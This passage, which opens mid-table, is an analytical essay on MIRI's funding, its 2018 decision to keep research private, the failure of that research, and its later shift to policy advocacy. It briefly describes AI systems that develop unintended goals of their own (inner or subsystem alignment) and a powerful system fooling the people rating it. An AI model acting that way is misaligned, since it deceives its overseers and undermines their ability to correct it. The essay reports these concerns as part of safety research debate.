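| 37.5% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 1 |

A donor with these numbers should prefer the theory as long as the chance of early arrival is below 37.5%. If the benefit of success were 200 units instead of 100, the theory would be the better choice up to about 69%, so a donor could think that AI would probably arrive too early and still fund it. The argument requires only a reasonable chance that AI will take a long time to arrive, or some chance that the theory would help with AI that came soon. Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years is compatible with every row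 of the table, because it is only a minimum.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on numbers nobody knows. If the imagined benefit is large enough, almost any unlikely project looks worth funding, including many that deserve no funding. Open Philanthropy needed some independent reason to think that MIRI's small chance was real, which is why the review mattered so much to its case. Open Philanthropy never said how large a "nontrivial" chance was. The closest published figure is Dewey's estimate of a 10% chance that a mature theory would significantly help.

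The argument also depends on how hard it was for MIRI to find other money. Open Philanthropy had expected few traditional funders to support such unusual work, but other donors gave MIRI roughly $2.7 million in the last weeks of 2017. MIRI could therefore replace Open Philanthropy's money more easily than the funder had reason to expect, at least while cryptocurrency prices were high.

Another reason to fund a group with unusual assumptions was that it could serve as insurance. If most safety research relies on similar assumptions, it may all fail together. But MIRI's theory provided less insurance than its originality suggests, because it would most likely be ready only if AI came late, when conventional approaches would also have had the most time to succeed. Suppose those approaches have a 60% chance of solving the problem by then, and MIRI's theory has an independent 5% chance of working.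 The theory then raises the overall chance of success by 2 percentage points. If the conventional approaches have an 80% chance, it adds only 1 point.

These arguments are a much stronger case for making some grant than for making one of $7.7 million. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, and he would put any further money into prizes for solving open technical problems. MIRI spent $6 million in 2019 and nearly $8 million in 2020. The later grants therefore paid for an organisation about twice as large as he had planned, and much of the growth was in software-based research that Open Philanthropy's advisors had not assessed in 2016.

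## Why did MIRI stop publishing most of its research in 2018?

MIRI stopped publishing most of its new results because it thought private research would go faster, and because it worried that a good theory of aligned AI might also help people build AGI sooner. It wanted to move fast in case AGI came soon, and to keep its ideas private in case AGI came late enough for others to use them to build more powerful AI. The policy is therefore weak evidence that MIRI expected either timeline. Donors helped make the policy possible, since an institute that has to impress funders every year can't easily hide its work.

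### A trial in 2017

The secrecy began as a trial in April 2017, when MIRI announced that it would keep its exploratory research private until at least late 2017. It could not tell whether the results would help people build more powerful AI and so bring AGI closer. Keeping the work private also meant that researchers would not have to assess the dangers of each new result. MIRI thought any group in this position should lean towards keeping its results private unless it had strong reasons to share them. It planned to review the projects in the autumn and decide whether to make any of them public.

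MIRI also mentioned that writing papers takes researchers' time, but it thought the benefits would often outweigh this. Nineteen months later, it listed the time researchers spend explaining their work as one of its five reasons for secrecy.

### The new research

By November 2018 the trial had become MIRI's normal practice. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI described the new research only in outline and said it would not release technical details anytime soon. The research grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun an early version about three years earlier.

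One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent that was as general but easy to inspect and align from the beginning. Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks by measuring how wrong a network's answers are and repeatedly changing its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. The trained network often works very well, but nobody designed the procedure it learned, and that procedure is hard to read. MIRI worried that such a network could end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. It compared this to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use birth control. MIRI wasn't trying to match machine learning for speed or convenience, and said its methods would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon.

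MIRI also looked for ways to make parts of a system's thinking transparent without returning to older kinds of AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. It experimented with alignment problems that it considered deeper than any previously tried out in software. Much of the code was in Haskell, which rejects a program if its parts don't fit together, so writing an idea in Haskell soon shows whether it is at least coherent. MIRI said the new work gave researchers more guidance as they went than agent foundations did, which was one reason it could now use good engineers as well as unusual mathematicians.

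Outsiders could only guess how the alternative to gradient descent might work. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a thread that Rob Bensinger of MIRI started on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that any model able to recognise cats will be complicated. He wondered whether people could organise the complexity into pieces small enough for a person to follow. MIRI admitted that it had few concrete demonstrations and that most outsiders would probably see no practical use for the work.

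The new research had the same weakness as agent foundations if AGI came soon. MIRI thought an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, so it did not try to make those systems more reliable. But if AGI came within ten years through deep learning, the research could help only if what people learned from it also applied to neural networks. MIRI hoped it would, and said agent foundations remained a major focus alongside the new work.

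### Five reasons for secrecy

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody made an explicit decision to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares gave five reasons, and warned that he was describing what he believed, not trying to persuade every reasonable person to do the same:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk from AI.
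2. Half-finished ideas are of little use to other people. Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and most scientists could wait until Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations. In the same way, most machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction.
3. Researchers make progress faster if they don't have to explain their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
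4. Insights into alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry about this.
5. Even if a worry turns out to be silly, a researcher who works in private can share the idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely.

Most of these reasons are about speed. MIRI's evidence for them came from retreats and research rooms where everyone understood that no ideas would be shared outside without a long process and everyone's support. Researchers there reported thinking more freely and brainstorming further. Elsewhere, several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't considered. MIRI feared that these might include most of the deep ideas it was looking for.

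David Manheim recognised the problem from work on biological threats, where people avoid discussing some dangers publicly in case they give someone ideas. However, these reports came from people who already believed that their own thoughts might be dangerous. A group without that belief would have had less to gain from working in private. The reports also don't show that the extra ideas were any good.

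The comparison with Faraday supports MIRI's decision less than it seems to, because in MIRI's own account Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. Faraday's notes were extremely valuable to someone other than their author. MIRI invited outsiders who shared its interests to get in touch or join the staff, but a person in Maxwell's position might not know there was anything to ask about.

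MIRI's case for not publishing also depended on its ideas being too raw to help other safety researchers but potentially useful to people building AI. Both can be true, because far more people work on building AI and an idea that is useless today may become useful in ten years. But by then it may also have become useful for safety.

### What MIRI expected to lose

MIRI expected five substantial drawbacks to keeping its research private. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, do less to speed up the work of people elsewhere, and get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about doing less to speed up outside work. It expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

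MIRI recruited partly through workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, where computer scientists spent four and a half days discussing AI risk. According to MIRI (2018), eight workshops that year led to one full-time research hire and about ten good candidates. By November 2018 MIRI had added two of the ten research staff it wanted by the end of 2019, and its *2018 in Review* (2019) counted three. We can't tell from these numbers whether secrecy slowed hiring, since MIRI had always been selective.

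These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but two things had changed since then. Before the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which brought many AI researchers into the discussion, MIRI had thought outreach was what it did best, but it no longer thought so. It also believed that most AGI safety work worldwide was now some form of outreach, so it preferred to spend its own time on the central research problems.

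Funding also made it easier for MIRI to stop publishing. MIRI had raised more in 2017 than in any earlier year and was in the second year of a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy. This funding had followed the success of a published paper on logical induction. MIRI did not say that any donor had asked for secrecy or approved it beforehand.

### Secrecy and the time left

MIRI wasn't sure whether its research would help people build AI, and explained why with two comparisons. The first was with interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds. A computer that can't store one third exactly might instead record that the number lies between 0.333 and 0.334, and carry both bounds through the rest of the calculation. This shows how large the rounding error could be, but it doesn't make anything run faster. If alignment theory is like this, MIRI should publish it as widely as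 possible once it is easy to explain.

The other comparison was with probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. A theory of alignment could likewise give people ideas for building more powerful AI. MIRI thought it was very hard to predict what an insight might lead to five or ten years later, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

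The danger of publishing depended on how soon AGI would arrive. If deep learning was already close to producing it, nobody would have time to use MIRI's ideas to speed up progress, so publishing them would do little harm. Many people at MIRI thought such short timelines were at least plausible, but the staff disagreed and were very uncertain. Soares would not commit to publishing, "a course of action that is safe only in worlds where timelines are short".

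With secrecy, MIRI hedged against both possibilities. The table sets out the main effects it described, together with some that its critics raised.

| | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI publishes** | little risk of speeding up AGI, but researchers lose time to writing and worrying | outsiders can build on the ideas, both for safety and for more powerful AI |
| **MIRI keeps results private** | MIRI's research goes faster, but outsiders have little time to use whatever it releases | the ideas don't speed up AGI, but outsiders can't learn from them |

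MIRI thought secrecy was better whether AGI was near or far off, so it could adopt the policy without its staff agreeing on a date. Someone certain that AGI would arrive within five years would have had little reason to fear that rivals would exploit MIRI's ideas, while someone certain that it was fifty years away would have had much less reason to rush.

The case for secrecy is less clear if AGI comes soon and outsiders have to apply the theory, because they will need time to understand it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI needs eight years to finish its research in public and 6.4 years in private. Researchers who have followed the work throughout then need one more year to apply it, while those new to it need three. The public route takes nine years and the private one 9.4, even though the research itself goes a quarter faster in private. MIRI knew that releasing its results late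 would leave others less time to build on them and lead to more wasted effort rediscovering them. It hoped to decide later whether to share each finding with everyone or only with trusted groups.

Donald Hobson, another commenter on LessWrong, objected that secrecy would make it harder for future researchers to prepare. He thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would normally prepare by reading its papers, and would arrive having thought about the right problems for years. Hobson suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it was confident they were safe. His objection matters more if AGI comes late. In that case, secrecy protects against faster AI but leaves fewer trained safety researchers, and MIRI did not estimate which effect was larger.

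### What stayed public

MIRI published *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's account of agents that are part of the world they reason about, just before it announced the policy. It covers four groups of problems, which MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) sets out. Most of them come from the 2014 agenda, some under new names. "Embedded world-models" includes logical uncertainty, decision theory keeps its old name, and "robust delegation" includes most of the problems of trusting a successor, tolerating human error and learning human values.

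Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of an AI system from working against one another, and especially of preventing a process inside the system from pursuing goals that nobody intended. It had no heading of its own in the 2014 agenda. It is close to MIRI's worry about gradient descent, so it connects agent foundations to machine learning more directly than most of the older topics do.

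MIRI continued to publish results, though it called the recent ones relatively small. One concerned a weakness in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a reasoner gives an unsettled mathematical statement, A, a probability of 50%. Someone then proves that A implies another statement, B, which the reasoner had also put at 50% and considered unrelated. This rules out the possibility that A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls to one third. Two more proofs of the same kind lower it to 20% and then 11%. Proofs that other statements imply A would raise it again. Someone who chooses which true theorems to reveal can therefore move the reasoner's probability for A up and down.

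This was one of the problems that had led MIRI to look beyond Bayesian methods and develop logical induction. Sam Eisenstat later showed that a Bayesian solution exists, and Demski explained it in an illustrated post. The result seems unlikely to help anyone build AGI sooner, which may be why MIRI was willing to publish it.

Garrabrant had taken over forecasting MIRI's progress from Soares. On the same scale from 1 to 5, he predicted 2018 scores of 3 for embedded world-models and decision theory, and 2 for robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Work on trusting a more capable successor had scored a 4 in 2017, although Soares had predicted a 1. The scores left out research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, so as more of the work became private, donors could learn less from them about MIRI's progress.

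### How readers and donors responded

Ben Pace, one of the most active commenters on the LessWrong thread, thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building up the field, but sensible for a group that meant to concentrate on research for at least a few years. Another commenter, TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI system does, understood MIRI's reasons but said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had.

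John Maxwell argued that having separate teams could be an advantage. He mentioned a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software independently and the majority decides when their programs disagree, because the three programs are unlikely to all contain the same mistake. The comparison works only if somebody eventually combines the teams' results, which might not happen for a long time under MIRI's policy.

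MIRI opened its annual fundraiser four days after it published the update, so donors could take the policy into account. The lower target, $500,000, would cover the gap between what MIRI had already raised that year and the $4.8 million it expected to spend in 2019. The higher target, $1.2 million, would cover spending of $5.5 million, the top of its range. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives the final total as $951,817, nearly twice the lower target but about $250,000 short of the higher one. The count on MIRI's fundraising page is slightly lower.

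The table compares this with the fundraisers before and after, using MIRI's *Fundraising Success* (2018) and MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

| Fundraiser | Total | Donors | Total per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | about $7,000 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | about $2,700 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | more than 250 | at most about $2,400 |

Almost as many people gave in 2018 as in 2017, so secrecy does not seem to have driven away many small donors at first. In an online matching event that ended on 27 November, MIRI received 64 qualifying donations in ether, and the runner-up received 22. The matching formula rewarded charities with many separate donors, and MIRI won over 91% of the matching money. The whole fundraiser raised 62% less than the year before, when cryptocurrency prices were much higher. Only about 6% of the money came from cryptocurrency holders, and about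 37% came from matching of all kinds.

The number of donors fell by up to 28% in 2019. Secrecy may have made some people less willing to give. But MIRI's budget was also much larger by then, and Open Philanthropy was paying for a large part of it, so a small gift made less difference. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that MIRI had run no other fundraiser since 2019.

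Charity reviewers had a harder problem, because they had to advise people about research they couldn't read. Larks's yearly reviews, which include the *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, compare what AI safety organisations produce with what they spend. Larks had donated to MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking and hard to replace. At the end of 2018 Larks decided not to donate to MIRI, mainly because of its secrecy but also because of its large budget and reserves.

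Larks accepted that some research might have to stay secret, and did not want donors to push anyone into publishing dangerous ideas. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. An outsider could not tell these cases apart, and a donor who funded secret work on trust would also be rewarding any future charlatan who made the same claim. MIRI's researchers were obviously intelligent, but Larks pointed out that talented groups have spent years in isolation on pointless work. Larks took the same view a year later, while praising a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and several colleagues, including Garrabrant, on inner alignment, which concerns trained systems that develop goals of their own.

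One reader replied that secrecy had changed less than Larks thought. Even when MIRI published everything, few people outside checked its work, and those who did, such as Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. That is fair about day-to-day criticism, but another reader noted that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a substantial grant after people it consulted had read the logical induction paper. Nobody could repeat that process with results MIRI kept private. A researcher whom MIRI funded, and who published most of their own work, thought Larks could judge an organisation by its public output without ruling it out for also keeping some private. By that standard, MIRI would have to justify a 2019 budget of $6 million with a modest number of public papers and posts.

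To get around the problem, Larks had suggested that major donors read the secret research and tell everyone else whether it deserved support. Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, and Open Philanthropy, the obvious candidate, did not mention one when it explained its later grants.

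## What became of the research after 2020?

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private research MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed". Agent foundations continued as a small programme after that work ended, until June 2024, when the team left MIRI because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected it to produce significant results in time. MIRI now campaigns for governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI. One of the two conditions in Open Philanthropy's 2016 judgement has largely come true, since the strongest AI systems come from deep learning. The other, that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, could still be met by 2036.

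### The December 2020 verdict

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported how the private research had gone to donors who could not read it. Soares wrote that MIRI had been searching for an alternative to gradient descent, but that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it for us to continue focusing our main efforts there". A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results.

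Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. He said they stopped because they were moving too slowly, given how far off they thought AGI was and how difficult they expected alignment to be. He thought a field with a deadline should drop slow work for projects with a real chance of success, but he had no such project to move to. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, and said MIRI's next directions were unlikely to resemble the ones popular elsewhere.

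Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old ideas, and some began new experiments. MIRI had spent almost $20 million from 2017 to 2020, and these directions had been its largest focus. It decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case when its plans were more solid.

MIRI received its biggest gifts in May 2021, five months after it publicly gave up its main project and before it had chosen another. An anonymous investor and Vitalik Buterin gave almost $20 million. They were backing the people at MIRI, or the cause, more than any research plan. MIRI's spending then fell to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest level in years, so a shortage of money can't have held the research back.

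### Agent foundations on the side

The 2020 verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI had researched in parallel. MIRI considered two pieces of that work the most interesting research it published that year.

One was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. AIXI and similar models assume an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them. Garrabrant instead started with the possible states of the whole world and arranged them in a table. Each row is something the agent might do, each column is something the environment might do, and each cell is the world that results. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, the rows are "take it" and "leave it", the columns are "rain" and "no rain", and the cells are the four possible days. The same worlds can also fill a table in which the agent is a whole household, so the boundary between agent and environment depends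 on how somebody divides up the situation. This suits an agent like Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on.

The other was infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything, but an infra-Bayesian one can, for example, describe what happens on even-numbered days and leave the odd ones open. The agent then chooses the action with the best guaranteed result, whatever happens on the odd days. MIRI valued the framework because it seemed to apply to many of the agenda's problems, including decision theory and the combination of probability with logic. Kosoy and Appel also published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* on the best estimates a fast program can make, the subject of the draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers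 in 2016.

These make progress on problems from the 2014 agenda, but they are still new frameworks for stating those problems. Soares had hoped to have, by 2020, a version of AIXI that could reason about a world containing itself.

A 2022 discussion shows how much the usefulness of such work depended on the time available. MIRI still wanted the first AGI to do only a few limited tasks, leaving humanity's values as a whole for later. A researcher who worked with infra-Bayesianism suspected that those values might be the easier target, because what an agent wants is probably a natural concept with a short mathematical description, whereas "undesirable" in "do this task without undesirable side effects" is very complex to define.

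Yudkowsky replied that people can only gather data about human preferences while systems are still weak enough to be safe, and that a powerful system could fool the people rating it, or take them apart. The researcher answered that the system could work out which programs the physical world was running before anyone switched it on, identify the ones that act like agents, and infer what those agents wanted, so nothing it did to people afterwards would change the answer.

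A MIRI staff member accepted that the limited system might turn out to be harder. But he thought that once people learned how to build AGI, they would have at most a few months or years before somebody else built a dangerous system, and that nobody could get the more ambitious system running in that time. The researcher expected people to make a lot of progress in understanding alignment before they knew how to build AGI, which would give the theory a long head start that it wouldn't have on MIRI's view.

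### Was it the time, the approach or the people?

MIRI's leaders mainly blamed a lack of time. MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and the whole field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A staff member had similarly said in 2022 that the research had produced some results, but too slowly to matter for humanity's survival.

"Too slow" is only a partial explanation, because research can be slow for many reasons. Any of the three causes that Soares suggested in 2020 would have slowed the work, and so would a shortage of good researchers. If a programme needs 25 years and has ten, a critic can attribute the 15-year gap to a slow method, while a defender can attribute it to an early deadline.

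In 2022 MIRI said it had no trouble paying researchers and meant to find funding for anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope". It was short of people who could produce promising new ideas, which it thought were rare, and of executives who could run a large project without much supervision. It had tried to find such executives in November 2021 with the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered more than $1 million for a collection of interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, to be used for training language models. Nobody who could build an organisation to produce the collection came forward. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which announced the project's end, machine learning had moved on, and data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later.

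Yudkowsky was even less hopeful. In September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, somebody asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were its dictator. His first answer was "I don't know", and he added that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". According to MIRI's summary, he thought the field had made almost no progress and had no promising ideas for changing this. Hiring more staff would not have solved that problem.

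By 2024 he and Soares had gone further and thought people should not attempt technical alignment at all with their present intelligence, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its new chief executive Malo Bourgon. They wanted people to enhance human thinking first, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. One reader replied that this kind of enhancement looked many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI looked only a few years away.

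This was a large change from 2016, when Soares expected important parts of the theory within five years. MIRI had come to think that it had less time before AGI and that the theory would take longer to develop. The longer development time would have been enough to defeat the programme even if AGI had stayed as distant as MIRI thought in 2013.

### From research to policy

In 2023, MIRI's main strategy became trying to get people more time, since they might need decades they didn't have. Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive, with Soares as president and Yudkowsky as chair of the board. They wanted governments to agree internationally to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments wouldn't do that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project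 later.

Bourgon gave two reasons. First, OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that AGI needed few or no new ideas. Second, the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought possible. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking each guest how likely AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he rated every other plan he knew of lower.

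Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and wanted it to concentrate on technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards. This work could include theoretical frameworks that drew on its experience with agent foundations. She also expected more from influencing decision-makers at the laboratories than from new laws within one to three years. Under her proposal, the theory could have been useful before it was finished, because regulators can use a clear definition without a complete account of reasoning.

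MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described the pause MIRI wanted as lasting "a very long time", long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward.

### The team leaves

The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022 because MIRI made no effort to expand it. MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI improved they became increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, as the forecasting project AI Impacts already did. They decided against both, and praised the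 team for "some stellar work".

Not all of the team's members had funding to continue. In August, Abram Demski, who had written *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The process leading to that decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had taken more since. He had not yet secured funding, so he set up a Patreon page to collect monthly subscriptions from the public.

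When MIRI (2024) posted the news on the forum LessWrong, one reader said he was surprised. He argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something, so MIRI should want to support research on problems it thinks people must eventually solve. Even if much smarter people were going to do that research, he said, they would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

He had a good point. MIRI had long wanted people to start on the theory early, and a successful pause would give them time to finish it. MIRI could also have afforded the researchers, because it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves. The best reply is that a pause is unlikely. If MIRI thought it had, say, a 5% chance of bringing one about, the theory would be useful mainly in that 5% of cases, while every hour its leaders spent on the pause would increase that chance. This justifies moving the leaders'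 attention to policy. It is a weaker reason for not sponsoring a small team that could raise its own money, though sponsorship would still have taken some management time.

### What MIRI does with its money now

Until its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI relied largely on money it received in 2020 and 2021, when donors knew it as an alignment research institute. Its reserves fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to about $10 million at the end of 2025. From 2023 onwards it put increasing effort into communication and policy, which was quite different from the mathematics that a donor in 2021 may have hoped to fund for several more years. The anonymous investor's spending cap held back the last part of the 2021 gift until 2025, the year MIRI published a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligent AI with anything like present techniques.

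Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) said the book would not make a profit because it had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was $8 million, of which $3.2 million was for outreach and $2.3 million for research. It now counts most of its governance work as research, and supports only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. In 2026 MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

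In 2024 MIRI did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund its newer work, but some did. Its December 2025 fundraiser drew about 350 donors, almost the same number as in 2018, but only 155 of them had given before. These returning donors gave 62% of the $1.8 million that came from individuals, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds.

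MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. His gift is larger than any grant Open Philanthropy made to MIRI and equals about two thirds of their total. It came when MIRI was doing very little of the research that Open Philanthropy had doubted, so it is good evidence that he values MIRI's present work or its people, but almost no evidence of what he thinks of agent foundations.

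### The 20-year judgement, ten years on

Deep learning now looks like a safe guess for the method that will produce transformative AI, at least if it arrives by 2036. The table compares some forecasts of the date, which still differ a great deal. The last column shows what each implies for AGI by about 2036.

| Who and when | Forecast | Chance of AGI by about 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research staff, 2017 | medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035 | roughly a quarter to a half |
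| Soares, 2021 | about 85% by 2070 | 44%, if the chance is the same every year |
| Most of MIRI's researchers, autumn 2023 | median of 9 years, mean of 14.6 | more than half |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | median of 2050, if AGI arrives this century | less than half |

The figure for Soares comes from *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, and the 2023 poll from Bourgon's update. Most of the researchers in that poll expected AGI in under ten years, and one outlier said 52 years. The panel's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It uses a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could transform the economy well before it met that standard, so someone could accept the panel's median of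 2050 and still think transformative AI quite likely by 2036.

MIRI's leaders ended up close to the advisors' conclusion, but for a different reason. The advisors mostly doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to the systems people were building, while Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would finish it in time. A long enough pause would make the theory worth finishing if MIRI's leaders were right, but if the advisors were right, the theory would be of little use for deep learning even after a 30-year pause.

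Some of MIRI's public work moved towards deep learning. Evan Hubinger's main project in 2020 compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with machine learning. He asked whether each had the right training goal, whether the trained system would really adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete with unsafe ones in cost and ability. The second question, inner alignment, is close to what *Embedded Agency* calls subsystem alignment. But Hubinger's paper compares training methods and doesn't offer a general account of how an agent should reason. It is better evidence that MIRI's concerns about AI carried over to neural networks than that its mathematics did.

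AI systems might also do the research themselves. In a 2026 memo, MIRI reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help. If systems like it could do 25 years of step-by-step thinking in two or three, the theory might still be ready in time. But the geometry conjecture was already a precise question, and most of the difficulty in agent foundations has been finding the right question. Garrabrant and his colleagues made progress on logical uncertainty by finding a definition that implied the properties they wanted. People would also have to trust the machine's answer, an objection Soares and Fallenstein raised in 2014. They could avoid this problem when the answer is a proof that a computer can check, but not when it is a proposal for what "aligned" should mean.

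### Judgements on the grants

People argued about the value of the earlier work when MIRI (2025) posted its fundraising appeal on the EA Forum. One commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. For secret projects, the commenter wanted to know at least how many hours had been spent and whether the projects were still running. The commenter also asked which projects had been great successes, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been reasonable bets.

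A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He called the later research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in essentially nothing. He dated that push to 2020 and 2021, though he seems to have meant the work MIRI started in 2017. He also said that MIRI was looking for donors who would pay for a variety of experiments, most of which would fail, and that donors who wanted to buy a known product should give less.

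This is much like Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017, and it makes the failure of the private research weak evidence that funding it was a mistake. Suppose a donor had thought the project equally likely to be a good bet, with a 10% chance of success, or a bad one, with a 1% chance. After it fails, the probability that it was a good bet drops only from 50% to 48%. But a donor could defend any failed long shot with the same arithmetic, which is why the commenter's questions matter. If results are such weak evidence, a donor has to judge how carefully MIRI chose its projects. The employee said he could not draw comparisons that would help outsiders evaluate MIRI's future projects.

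His praise for agent foundations is also about something narrower than the grants' goal, which was to reduce the risk from AI. An idea can become basic to how people talk about agency without making any AI system safer.

Other commenters attacked MIRI's record on deep learning. One quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, which argued that the systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 were hand-coded, that he had been highly sceptical of neural networks for years, and that MIRI's story had stayed the same when the technology changed completely. Collier did credit him with admitting his mistake about neural networks. The employee replied that whether AI was hand-coded or built with deep learning had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's view, and that a sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe either way, and harder still if people grew it without understanding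 its parts.

That may be a fair defence of the warning, since someone can be wrong about how AGI will work and still be right that it is dangerous. But it doesn't defend the research, because a theory meant to guide the design of AGI is worth much less if developers build it another way.

The employee's one checkable claim was that MIRI's staff are "pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's probability of success. But the forecasts MIRI had published did not cover the private research.
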